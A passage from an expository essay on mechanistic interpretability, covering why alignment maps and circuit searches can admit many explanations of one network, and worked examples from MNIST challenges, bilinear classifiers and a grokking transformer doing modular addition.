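The adding network shows how the proof works. Suppose it really adds $y$ and $z$ first, and we want to show that it adds $x$ and $y$ first. Because no two inputs produce the same activations, we can choose a map that records the whole input in each new coordinate. Swapping the coordinate for $S$ from (4,5,6) into (1,2,3) then gives a combination that no input produces, so the map can convert it back into any activations that aren't already taken. We choose activations that make the network output 12, such as ones very close to its activations for (3,4,5). There are always enough to choose from, because a small enough change to the activations doesn't change the output.

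We can do the same for every other swap, and the network will pass them all. But it passes because we built the proposed algorithm's answers into the map. We chose the activations for the outputs they would produce, so the network only had to produce those outputs.

### What a narrow layer can break

In a small ReLU network, the assumption most likely to fail is that there are no collisions, because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero and a narrow layer has few other units to keep the inputs apart. In the exclusive-or network, (0,1) and (1,0) collide, since both give $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. The algorithm that stores $x_1$ and then compares it with $x_2$ solves the task, but no map can align it with the hidden layer. If a swap from (0,0) sets the stored $x_1$ to 0, the output should be 1 when the base is (0,1) and 0 when the base is (1,0). The hidden layer is the same for both bases,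 so the network must give the same output for both, which is wrong for one of them. Over all 16 pairs, the IIA can be at most 10/16, or 62.5%, however complicated the map.

In the running network, many different images must also share the same hidden activations. There are $256^{784} = 2^{6272}$ possible images, but if a computer stores each of the 128 activations in 32 bits, the hidden layer has at most $2^{4096}$ states. These collisions matter less, however, because a test uses at most the 70,000 images in MNIST, which could easily all have different activations.

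A narrow layer can also have too few units. The proof needs a spare unit, so the exclusive-or network's hidden layer can hold only one variable. With very few units, some labels might never have the highest logit. If a single unit fed all ten logits of a digit classifier and there were no biases, only the digits with the largest and smallest output weights could have the highest logit without a tie. But such a network couldn't solve the task, and if a network does solve it without ties, every label that occurs is reachable.

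If an assumption fails, the theorem doesn't apply, and an unrestricted map may still succeed. The collision in the exclusive-or network, however, makes a perfect alignment with that algorithm impossible.

### Four groups of numbers

The theorem says that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it by training. Sutter and colleagues tried this on a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. Its input is four groups of four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and it has to say whether

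$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

so the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. They compared three algorithms. One first works out whether each pair matches, one works out only whether the left pair matches, and one just stores $x_1$ and does the rest in a single step. They also compared three types of map: single units, rotations, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network.

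With rotations, the IIA for the two matching algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer. This would usually suggest that the network has mostly combined the two matches into an answer by then. But with non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. So the conclusion about where the variables are depends on the type of map.

Networks with random weights can't do the task at all, yet with the most complex map, the IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs was still over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. During training, simpler maps gradually caught up. A layer with random weights still contains the information about the four groups, so a strong enough map can compare the groups itself and produce activations that lead to the right answer. Strong probes have long raised a similar concern.

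The algorithm that stores $x_1$ stayed near 50% with all three types of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. A follow-up experiment suggested that the map was too small. There were no collisions among 1,280,000 random inputs, so the information about $x_1$ was apparently still there. With that many training examples, the map couldn't get above 55% even on those examples, but with only 1,000 it got over 99% of them right. The task is difficult partly because the map has to tell apart states that the network has made almost identical. In the third layer, the closest states from inputs in which the same pairs matched were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs in which different pairs matched were about 0.015 apart.

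I think this result is more reassuring than it first looks. The theorem shows that the existence of a perfect map isn't evidence, but the maps people can train are limited, and this one failed on a variable that is of little use to the network once it has compared $x_1$ with $x_2$. That doesn't make the test reliable in general, since the same type of map did well on random networks with a different algorithm.

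With a non-linear map, the proposed algorithm also aligned perfectly with untrained language models from the Pythia family, at every size tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The test was a version of the names task (the one with John, Mary and the book), and only the two larger models learned it.

### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, and that we have to choose which assumption to make. They don't conclude that causal abstraction is useless. There are several ways to make this choice.

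One option is to allow only linear maps. A network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it makes sense to look for variables that weighted sums can pick out. With this restriction, the proof no longer applies, because it needs a map that can treat every combination of coordinates separately. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps was close to perfect only after full training and roughly followed the model's accuracy, as we would hope.

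But some variables may not be encoded linearly. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A rotation can still pick out the plane that contains the circle. Cases where no small set of directions contains the variable are more serious. Linear maps also sometimes got a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can contribute part of the answer. They also don't prevent the subspace illusion, since a linear map can pick out the direction $d$ in the three-unit example.

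We could accept a non-linear map but count its complexity against it. However, nobody has a principled way to say how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity, and researchers never settled the same question for probes. A more practical approach is to report the IIA for maps of several sizes, on both the trained network and an untrained copy. If the trained network scores well with a map that fails on the untrained copy, training has made a difference. This comparison takes little compute for small networks, and I would want to see it with any result that uses a non-linear map, although it can't show that the proposed algorithm is the one the network uses.

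**The map should work on new inputs.** The map in the proof is a huge lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. They emphasise that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on other data. Their map for the names task failed on names that weren't in its training data.

This requirement can be strict or loose, depending on what counts as new. The over-80% result for random networks came from inputs that weren't used to train the map, but they were random numbers of the same kind as the training inputs. Changing the names was a harder test because what the map had learned about particular names no longer helped. For the adding network, we could train the map without any swaps that involve a 7, then test it on those swaps.

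This seems the best of the three requirements because it tests whether the map has picked up something that the network treats generally. It works best together with the restriction to linear maps, which limits how much of the algorithm the map can compute by itself. But it can be too strict. If the network has only learned special cases, as the ordinary ResNet18 had, even a correct map will fail on new ones. We would then need to check the network's answers on those inputs to see whether the map or the network was at fault.

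## When several explanations fit the same network

Even if an alignment map is linear and works on new inputs, a different explanation of the same network may do just as well. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to networks, calling explanations identifiable if only one of them meets a fixed set of standards.

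### Rivals and levels of description

Two explanations of a network can both be right if one is a less detailed version of the other. In the exclusive-or network with two hidden units, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on. It is also positive whenever at least one input is on. The second description follows from the first, but leaves out whether one or two inputs are on.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where they place it in the network. For exclusive-or, one algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then combines the answers. Another checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is. Both give the right outputs through different intermediate steps.

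To explain a network, researchers can either find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as most work based on causal tracing does, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in distributed alignment search. The 2025 study examined whether either approach leads to a single explanation.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes exclusive-or perfectly and is small enough for a computer to try every sub-network. Of these, 85 gave the right answer for every input.

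They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading assigns 0 or 1 to each of a unit's activations, so that the unit acts as an AND gate, an OR gate or some other gate. A reading is acceptable if the gates' values always agree with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable readings on average, for a total of roughly 45,000 explanations of one network with six hidden units.

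The network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. It has only one valid circuit, because deleting any of its six connections makes it wrong on some input. But $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2, and there is more than one way to divide these values:

- If 1 and 2 both count as "1", $h_1$ is an OR gate, $h_2$ is an AND gate, and the output is "OR but not AND".
- If only the value 1 counts as "1", $h_1$ has already computed exclusive-or, the output just copies it, and $h_2$ does nothing.

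Both explanations fit the activations on all four inputs, but we can distinguish them by copying $h_2$ from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1). This changes the output from 1 to −1, whereas the output would stay at 1 if $h_2$ had no effect.

Other readings differ only in which activations count as 0 and which count as 1. For example, $h_1$ can be read as NOR instead of OR. These are the same explanation with the labels swapped, and the 536 may include some of them.

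Swaps don't always rule out all but one explanation, though. Starting from algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tested only the two described above and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so by this measure the network counted as an implementation of either.

#### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Across the sizes tested, one median count rose from 38 to about 910,000 and another from 8 to about 3,700. Training one network on more Boolean functions at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, probably because units needed for several functions leave less spare capacity for alternatives. The results for a single function may therefore exaggerate the problem for networks that perform more tasks.

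They also trained a network to tell MNIST zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit of the whole network. The whole network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits, provided that the last layers were tested on activations the earlier layers really produce. This bound may not hold for the number of *minimal* circuits, since the intact earlier layers may contain parts that the circuit could do without.

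Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in much larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The proof relies on a large model having so many possible sub-networks that some very different ones must produce nearly the same scores. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences in score don't change the answer.

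### Running a circuit alone

Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed. How much does the count depend on that? An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, is small enough to work out in full. It has two inputs and six components, where $\oplus$ means exclusive-or:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

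The output is $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \dots \oplus v_6$, which always equals $x_2$ because the other terms cancel.

Sixteen of the 64 possible sets of components compute $x_2$ when run alone. Half of them include $v_6$, which is always 0, so there are eight if we ignore $v_6$. One of these eight is $v_1$ by itself, and another is the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$.

Now suppose we keep the excluded components and give each one its value from another input, chosen independently for each component. Each of $v_1$ to $v_5$ can be 0 or 1, and changing any one of them changes the output, so a valid circuit must include all five. Only two of the 16 circuits pass, and they differ only in whether they include $v_6$.

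If all the excluded components take their values from the *same* other input, all 16 circuits pass again. The whole network and the circuit both compute $x_2$, so the excluded components' total contribution must be 0 on every input.

The number of explanations can therefore go from 16 to 2 without any change in the network. The count of 85 for the trained network may depend just as much on deletion, but we can't tell without repeating the search with other replacements. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) accept the usual criticisms of zero ablation but think deletion may still be justified in some cases.

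The choice of ablation method also matters in trained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons. Zero ablation and resampling (using values from other inputs) gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

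### Edits that separate the candidates

Explanations can also differ over what a network responds to. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) used images of three coloured MNIST digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The pointer selects the left digit if it is small and the right digit if it is large. The network then has to classify the selected digit as large or small. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, much as in Colored MNIST, so a network could classify every image correctly using either shape or hue.

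Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no mistakes on held-out images of the same kind. But when the experimenters changed one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones just as often, so the networks had apparently learned hue. When one digit in ten had a random hue during training, the error fell to 3% as the number of images grew.

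More images of the original kind wouldn't have revealed the difference. Let $P$ and $P'$ be two accounts of a network that fit all the data, and let $R(P,P')$ be the share of possible edits on which they disagree. For any account $G$ that an observer might settle on,

$$R(G,P) + R(G,P') \ge R(P,P')$$

because wherever $P$ and $P'$ disagree, $G$ disagrees with at least one of them. If $P$ and $P'$ disagree on 26% of edits, $G$ is wrong on at least 13% for one of the two networks they describe.

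So the observer has to intervene. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a method for choosing the interventions:

1. Start with every candidate account that fits the observed images.
2. Find the cheapest edit for which two candidates predict clearly different outputs (more than 0.05 apart, in their experiment).
3. Make the edit, run the network, and discard the candidates that got it wrong.
4. Repeat until no edit within a chosen cost limit separates any two of the remaining candidates.

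Recolouring a digit counts as a change equal to the difference in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and swapping it for a digit of the other size counts as a change of 1. If the true account was a candidate at the start, the method never discards it, so every candidate left at the end agrees with the network to within 0.05 on every edit within the limit. These candidates can still differ in ways that none of the allowed edits reveals, so the method does not necessarily identify a single explanation.

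They tested the method on networks with a more convenient design, in which each digit has its own small convolutional network that ends in a single unit. For the 15 networks that the candidate explanations could describe, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. The total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random edits with the same stopping rule. The true explanation was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every guarantee held in all 1,728 runs on those images.

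#### When the true account is missing

Three further networks violated the assumption that the true account is among the candidates. A separate part of each network read the pointer digit and chose between left and right, so the pointer's own unit had no effect on the output, although it did under every candidate. The method still correctly described how the networks responded to edited images. But when the experimenters could also overwrite the pointer's unit and the cost limit was 1, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee.

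Those runs showed no sign of a problem because the method makes only those interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about the pointer's unit. The remedy is to make some interventions at random, and twenty of these exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If an account is wrong about a share $\rho$ of the allowed interventions, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss the error is $(1-\rho)^n$. For an account that is wrong about 5% of them, twenty checks find an error 64% of the time, and it takes 59 checks to reach 95%.

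A network with an ordinary hidden layer would be harder to test this way, because it has no dedicated unit for each digit. We would first have to find an alignment, which brings back the problem that several can fit.

### When two interpretations are the same

To count explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

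Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so one method estimates whether two particular networks implement the same one. It makes variants of each network by changing only parts that don't affect the network's behaviour. It then tests whether a network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are closer if a linear map converts one into the other more accurately. If the other network is closer about half the time, the score, called *congruity*, is 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0. The method doesn't require identifying either network's algorithm.

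They checked the congruity score on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the names task with John and Mary, it was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, which is consistent with earlier findings that they use different circuits.

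Equivalence in this sense depends on the level of description. If an interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs, every network that gives the same answers implements it, but if it specifies every weight, only an exact copy does. Sun and Toneva argue that without a fixed level, equivalence is not a useful notion. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that if we allow any alignment map, nearly all successful networks count as implementing the same algorithms.

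The score is more useful for comparing networks than for choosing between explanations of one network. A high score between two exclusive-or networks would suggest that they work alike, but we would still have thousands of possible explanations for both. To use the method, we also have to know which parts of a network don't matter, and we usually learn this from a circuit search, which involves its own choices.

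### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation. If we want to predict or control what a network does, any explanation that lets us do so is good enough, even if thousands of others would work too.

This is reasonable if the explanations really predict equally well. In the six-component example, though, the circuit containing only $v_1$ predicts every output correctly but suggests that changing $v_2$ has no effect. In fact, changing $v_2$ by itself reverses the output, so someone who used this circuit to decide which parts were safe to edit would get a wrong answer.

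If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention we might want to make, the choice between them seems to make no practical difference. Where their predictions differ, we can try the intervention and find out which is wrong. The practical reply therefore works only for explanations that have been compared on those interventions. Good predictions on ordinary data aren't enough, since the hue networks were perfect on ordinary data.

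The evidence on whether alternative circuits are interchangeable is mixed. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* differed in structure but did the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found with different, equally defensible analysis choices and finds that they aren't functionally interchangeable, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on a single published circuit.

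### Preferring the simplest

Another reply is to accept the simplest explanation that works. For circuits this usually means the smallest, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal":

| Type of circuit | What it requires, besides being valid | Example from the six components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
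| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No valid circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

The third circuit is subset-minimal even though it is twice the size of the smallest. This example has five subset-minimal circuits, so only the strictest meaning of "minimal", smallest in size, gives a unique answer here. Even under that meaning, a network with two duplicate units, either of which is enough, has two minimal circuits.

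Finding the smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard for fully connected networks, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. It is NP-hard even to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input. The problem stays hard for shallow networks, and settling for an approximately smallest circuit doesn't generally help.

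These results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Some weaker questions are easy even in the worst case. For example, we can find a quasi-minimal circuit for one image in the running network by listing the 128 hidden units in any order and deleting them from the start of the list. The label is right with none deleted. If it is wrong with all of them deleted, then at some point deleting one more unit changes it from right to wrong, and binary search finds such a point in seven tests. The units left just before that deletion form a valid circuit with at least one unit it can't lose, but it may contain many that it doesn't need.

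A more basic objection is that the network may not work in the simplest way, especially after training with dropout. In the six-component example, $v_1$ is the smallest circuit, but four other components also affect the output. The smallest circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on its own, but the intact network may produce it quite differently.

### Showing that the rest doesn't matter

Hadad and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement. A circuit should keep the network's logits nearly the same for every set of values that the excluded parts could take as the input varies over a given region. Testing samples can't establish this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. The researchers instead use verification software, which proves limits on a network's outputs over a whole region. They apply it to the network joined to a copy of itself. The original supplies the values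 for the excluded parts, and the copy runs the circuit with those values.

On an MNIST network, they compared circuits found in the usual ways with circuits found by a search that required a proof at each step:

| Value given to excluded units during the search | Average circuit size | Share that pass the strict test | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20.0 units | 58.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Mean | 19.2 units | 55.7% | under 0.1 seconds |
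| Any value in the range, with proof | 17.0 units | 100% | 715 seconds |

The 100% is true by construction. It is more surprising that the proven circuits were no larger than those found by sampling. In another test, which made small changes to the image instead of to the excluded units, only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling passed, and the proven circuits were about three units larger.

This requirement can rule out some rivals. In a network with one hidden layer, such as the running example, any two circuits that pass must share at least one unit if the test lets excluded units take any combination of the values they have on real images. The circuits could still differ in their other units. If two circuits with no units in common both passed, we could give one circuit's units their values for a 3 and the other's their values for an 8. The network would then have to output both labels,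 which is impossible.

The strongest objection is that, as with interchange interventions, we might reject a good explanation because it fails in a state that no image produces. We can avoid this by allowing only combinations that come from a single image, but then all 16 circuits in the six-component example pass again. Without that restriction, the test can also force us to include so many parts that the result explains little. The proofs are slow even for MNIST networks, so they aren't yet feasible for the largest current models.

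A proof that the other units don't matter also leaves open what the remaining ones compute. In the exclusive-or network with two hidden units, both units are in the circuit, yet two different readings fit all its activations, and rejecting one of them required a swap. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence, which makes sense here because a circuit test and a swap can rule out different mistakes.

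## How completely small networks have been explained

How complete an explanation is depends on the standard we use. The easiest is naming the parts that matter, as a circuit search does. Stating a rule that predicts the network's outputs is harder. Deriving the behaviour from the weights is harder still. Such a derivation would let someone who had never run the network say what it does and how often it is wrong.

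A rule can predict every output of a network without explaining how the network computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a rule behaviourally faithful. They call an explanation *explanatorily* faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

### A secret labelling of MNIST

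Researchers usually choose which network to explain, and they tend to choose one they expect to succeed with. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, wanted a test that they couldn't choose. In February 2023 Casper made up a rule that divided the MNIST images about equally into two classes, here called "yes" and "no" instead of the original 1 and 0. Casper then trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels and published the network but not the rule. The network labeled 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper also gave hints, including that one sentence could describe the rule and that a particular MNIST image, a handwritten 1, might help.

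Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in these steps:

1. They started from the last hidden layer, which has 200 units and feeds the two logits. Only the difference between the logits affects the label, so they had one direction to explain.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Two directions covered roughly 90% of the variation. Plotted along these two, the images formed a V, with the "no" images at the corner and the "yes" images along both arms.
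3. They generated images that excite each unit. Most of the clear ones looked either like a 1 or like a 1 in negative, and the two kinds of unit pointed along different arms.
4. They put the hint picture through the network, and it landed at the far end of one arm. The furthest image on the other arm was an ordinary 0, which led nowhere. Then they tried the hint picture with its brightness inverted, and it fitted the other arm perfectly.
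5. They tried out formulas for similarity until one separated the labels cleanly.

The formula they settled on was

$$s(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\big(t_i - \tfrac12\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of a pixel in the image, from 0 to 255, and $t_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture, from 0 to 1. The label is "no" if $s$ is between −17,305 and −7,762, and "yes" otherwise. This rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of the images.

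As Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, explains, the true rule used a different measure, the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in brightness between the image and the hint picture. Images at a small or large distance were "yes", and those in between were "no". The two rules are nearly the same, though. Put both images on a scale from 0 to 1. If a pixel of the hint picture is pure black or pure white, then

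$$|x_i - t_i| = t_i - 2x_i\,\big(t_i - \tfrac12\big)$$

so for a picture without greys, the distance is a constant minus twice $s$. With the right thresholds, the two rules could disagree only because of the grey pixels in the hint picture. The network itself breaks Casper's rule on more than 4% of the test images, so we shouldn't expect any simple rule to predict it perfectly.

### What the interventions added

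Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect similarity to the 1, 31 that detect similarity to its inverse, and 121 that are useless. Both kinds of detector push the label towards "yes". The network answers "no" when neither kind is active enough.

Ablating the 31 inverse-detectors should therefore have turned some "yes" labels into "no", but when the pair set these units to zero, almost every image became a "yes". This happened because the units are below zero when they detect nothing. Suppose such a unit is normally at −2, rises to 3 for a suitable image, and has a weight of 1 towards "yes". Setting it to zero adds 2 to the "yes" score of every image where it detects nothing, as a weak detection would.

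They then ablated units by setting each to its minimum over the dataset, its value when it detects nothing. The results were as predicted. For images similar to the inverse, ablating the 31 inverse-detectors reduced agreement with the network's usual labels to 50%, no better than chance, while ablating the 48 1-detectors had little effect. For images similar to the 1, the results were reversed.

*Causal scrubbing* tests the whole hypothesis at once, by replacing activations at random wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter:

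- A useless unit gets its value from any other image.
- A 1-detector that should be inactive gets its value from another image for which it should be inactive.
- A 1-detector that should be active gets its value from an image with nearly the same similarity score.
- The inverse-detectors follow the same two rules, with the inverse in place of the 1.

When all of these replacements were made together, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Because the classes are about equal in size, completely random replacements would have preserved about 50%. This share fell below 93% only when the replacement images could differ by more than 1% in similarity.

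This is strong evidence that the explanation is nearly right, but the hypothesis came from the plot, the generated images and the hint, not from the interventions. The interventions corrected a mistaken assumption about what an inactive detector looks like and showed that about 6% of the labels didn't fit the explanation. They couldn't have shown that the true rule used L1 distance, because a hypothesis using L1 distance would have sorted the images almost identically.

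Casper regrets giving the picture as a hint, because it let another person find the rule by playing with the model without looking inside. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it, which is plausible but can't be checked now. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified the parts that matter and found a rule that predicts the outputs, but they didn't derive the similarity score from the convolutional weights in the earlier layers.

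### Whether a 1-detector has a concept of a one

Under the "1-detector" rule, about 17,000 of the 60,000 training images count as similar to the 1. The whole training set contains only about 6,700 ones, so despite the unit's name, at least 10,000 of the images in this group are other digits.

Many of them are probably there because they contain little ink. Since $t_i - \tfrac12$ is never less than −½, the score $s$ can't be lower than minus half the image's total brightness. Any image with a total brightness below 15,524, about 60% of the MNIST average, therefore scores above −7,762 and counts as similar to the 1, whatever its shape and even if it is blank.

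The 48 units still meet Harding's conditions for representation fairly well. They carry information about how similar an image is to one particular picture, the network uses that information, and a unit could misrepresent the similarity. But they represent only that similarity, because it is what the labels rewarded. If a thin 7 activates them, they aren't misrepresenting it as a 1. The task didn't require the network to tell ones from other digits, so the detectors aren't even a proxy for a concept of the marks.

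### Digits read from the weights

Another approach is to change the network's design so that its weights are easier to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained digit classifiers with a *bilinear* layer, which has no ReLU. Each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. Every logit is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, $x^\top Q x$, where the matrix $Q$ comes directly from the weights. Linear algebra turns this into a sum of squares:

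$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The directions $v_i$ are called eigenvectors, and the numbers $\lambda_i$, called eigenvalues, measure how much each direction counts for or against the digit. This rewriting of the layer is exact and uses no images.

Exclusive-or shows how much easier this can be. A bilinear unit can calculate it as $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, for which

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

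has one eigenvector, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 2, and another with eigenvalue 0. The explanation is that the output depends on the difference between the inputs. In the ReLU version, the same task took two units whose separate patches gave recoveries of −1 and 2.

In the digit classifiers, each eigenvector can be drawn as an image. For each digit, the most important positive eigenvector looks like a curve specific to that digit or like a typical example of it. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to different positions of the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two respond to the bottom part. A negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from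 different random starts had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

This is much closer to the story of strokes and loops than anything in the weights of 3Blue1Brown's network. But it depends on how the networks were trained. Without noise added to the training images, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge. An eigenvector also responds equally to a stroke and to its negative, since squaring removes the sign. The weights determine exactly how much each picture contributes, but people still have to interpret the pictures.

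Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvectors causally affect the network's output. They used only the weights to make a faint pattern that should push images towards the label 3. Adding such patterns to images lowered accuracy far more than adding the same pixels in random order, and led the network to give more images the intended wrong label.

They then trained a bilinear network on Casper's task, because their method doesn't work on Casper's convolutional network. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Someone who knew nothing about the labels could have seen the target digit by drawing that eigenvector as an image.

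The task suits bilinear layers unusually well, though. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule says "no" when $s$ is within about 4,772 of −12,534, so it amounts to asking whether $(s + 12{,}534)^2$ is large. Squaring a weighted sum plus a constant is exactly what a bilinear unit with a bias can do. (Pearce and colleagues describe the rule in terms of cosine similarity, not L1 distance, so their labels may also have differed a little from Casper's.)

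### Addition on a circle

The best-known derivation of a network's algorithm comes from a task without images. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 113. Both numbers are between 0 and 112, and the answer starts again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still got most of the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*.

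The trained network works like this:

1. It places each number on a circle, by turning $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, called the frequency.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two positions, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights calculate $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
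4. The logit for $c$ adds these values up over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With one frequency, the right answer would barely score higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Adding all five frequencies with equal weight widens the gap, since that wrong answer then scores only about 1.40 and the right answer scores 5.

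Three findings support this account. The weights from the hidden units to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in a single frequency explains over 85% of each unit's variance. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

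Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the hidden activations outside the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. They formed a precise hypothesis about the weights before running these ablations, so the results could have contradicted it in many ways.

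The network also bears on what it takes to have a concept of a number. It correctly added pairs it had never seen because it has one state for each number and uses that state in every sum. Within this task, that roughly satisfies the Generality Constraint. But every true sum modulo 113 stays true if we double all the numbers, or multiply them all by any other whole number from 1 to 112. Training on sums therefore supplies only the relations among the numbers, which can't settle which state is the one for 3.

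#### Gaps in the evidence

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) set out the evidence a complete explanation needs. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps. Each step of the algorithm should give the right result when it starts from the network's own activations, and substituting it for the matching part of the network should hardly change the output. The same should be true of the first several steps together, because small errors can build up. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time.

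Nanda and colleagues have been criticized for testing the steps separately but not in sequence. This seems slightly too strong, because they also replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which covers the whole calculation from input to output, and the loss improved. Still, that test used five fitted coefficients and did not check the intermediate steps.

Palumbo and colleagues applied their standard to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Its first layer reads the clauses, and its second tries different assignments of true and false to the variables, which is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments. The researchers had to describe part of the second layer with automatically learned decision trees, because looking at its attention wasn't enough.

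#### Other operations and other mechanisms

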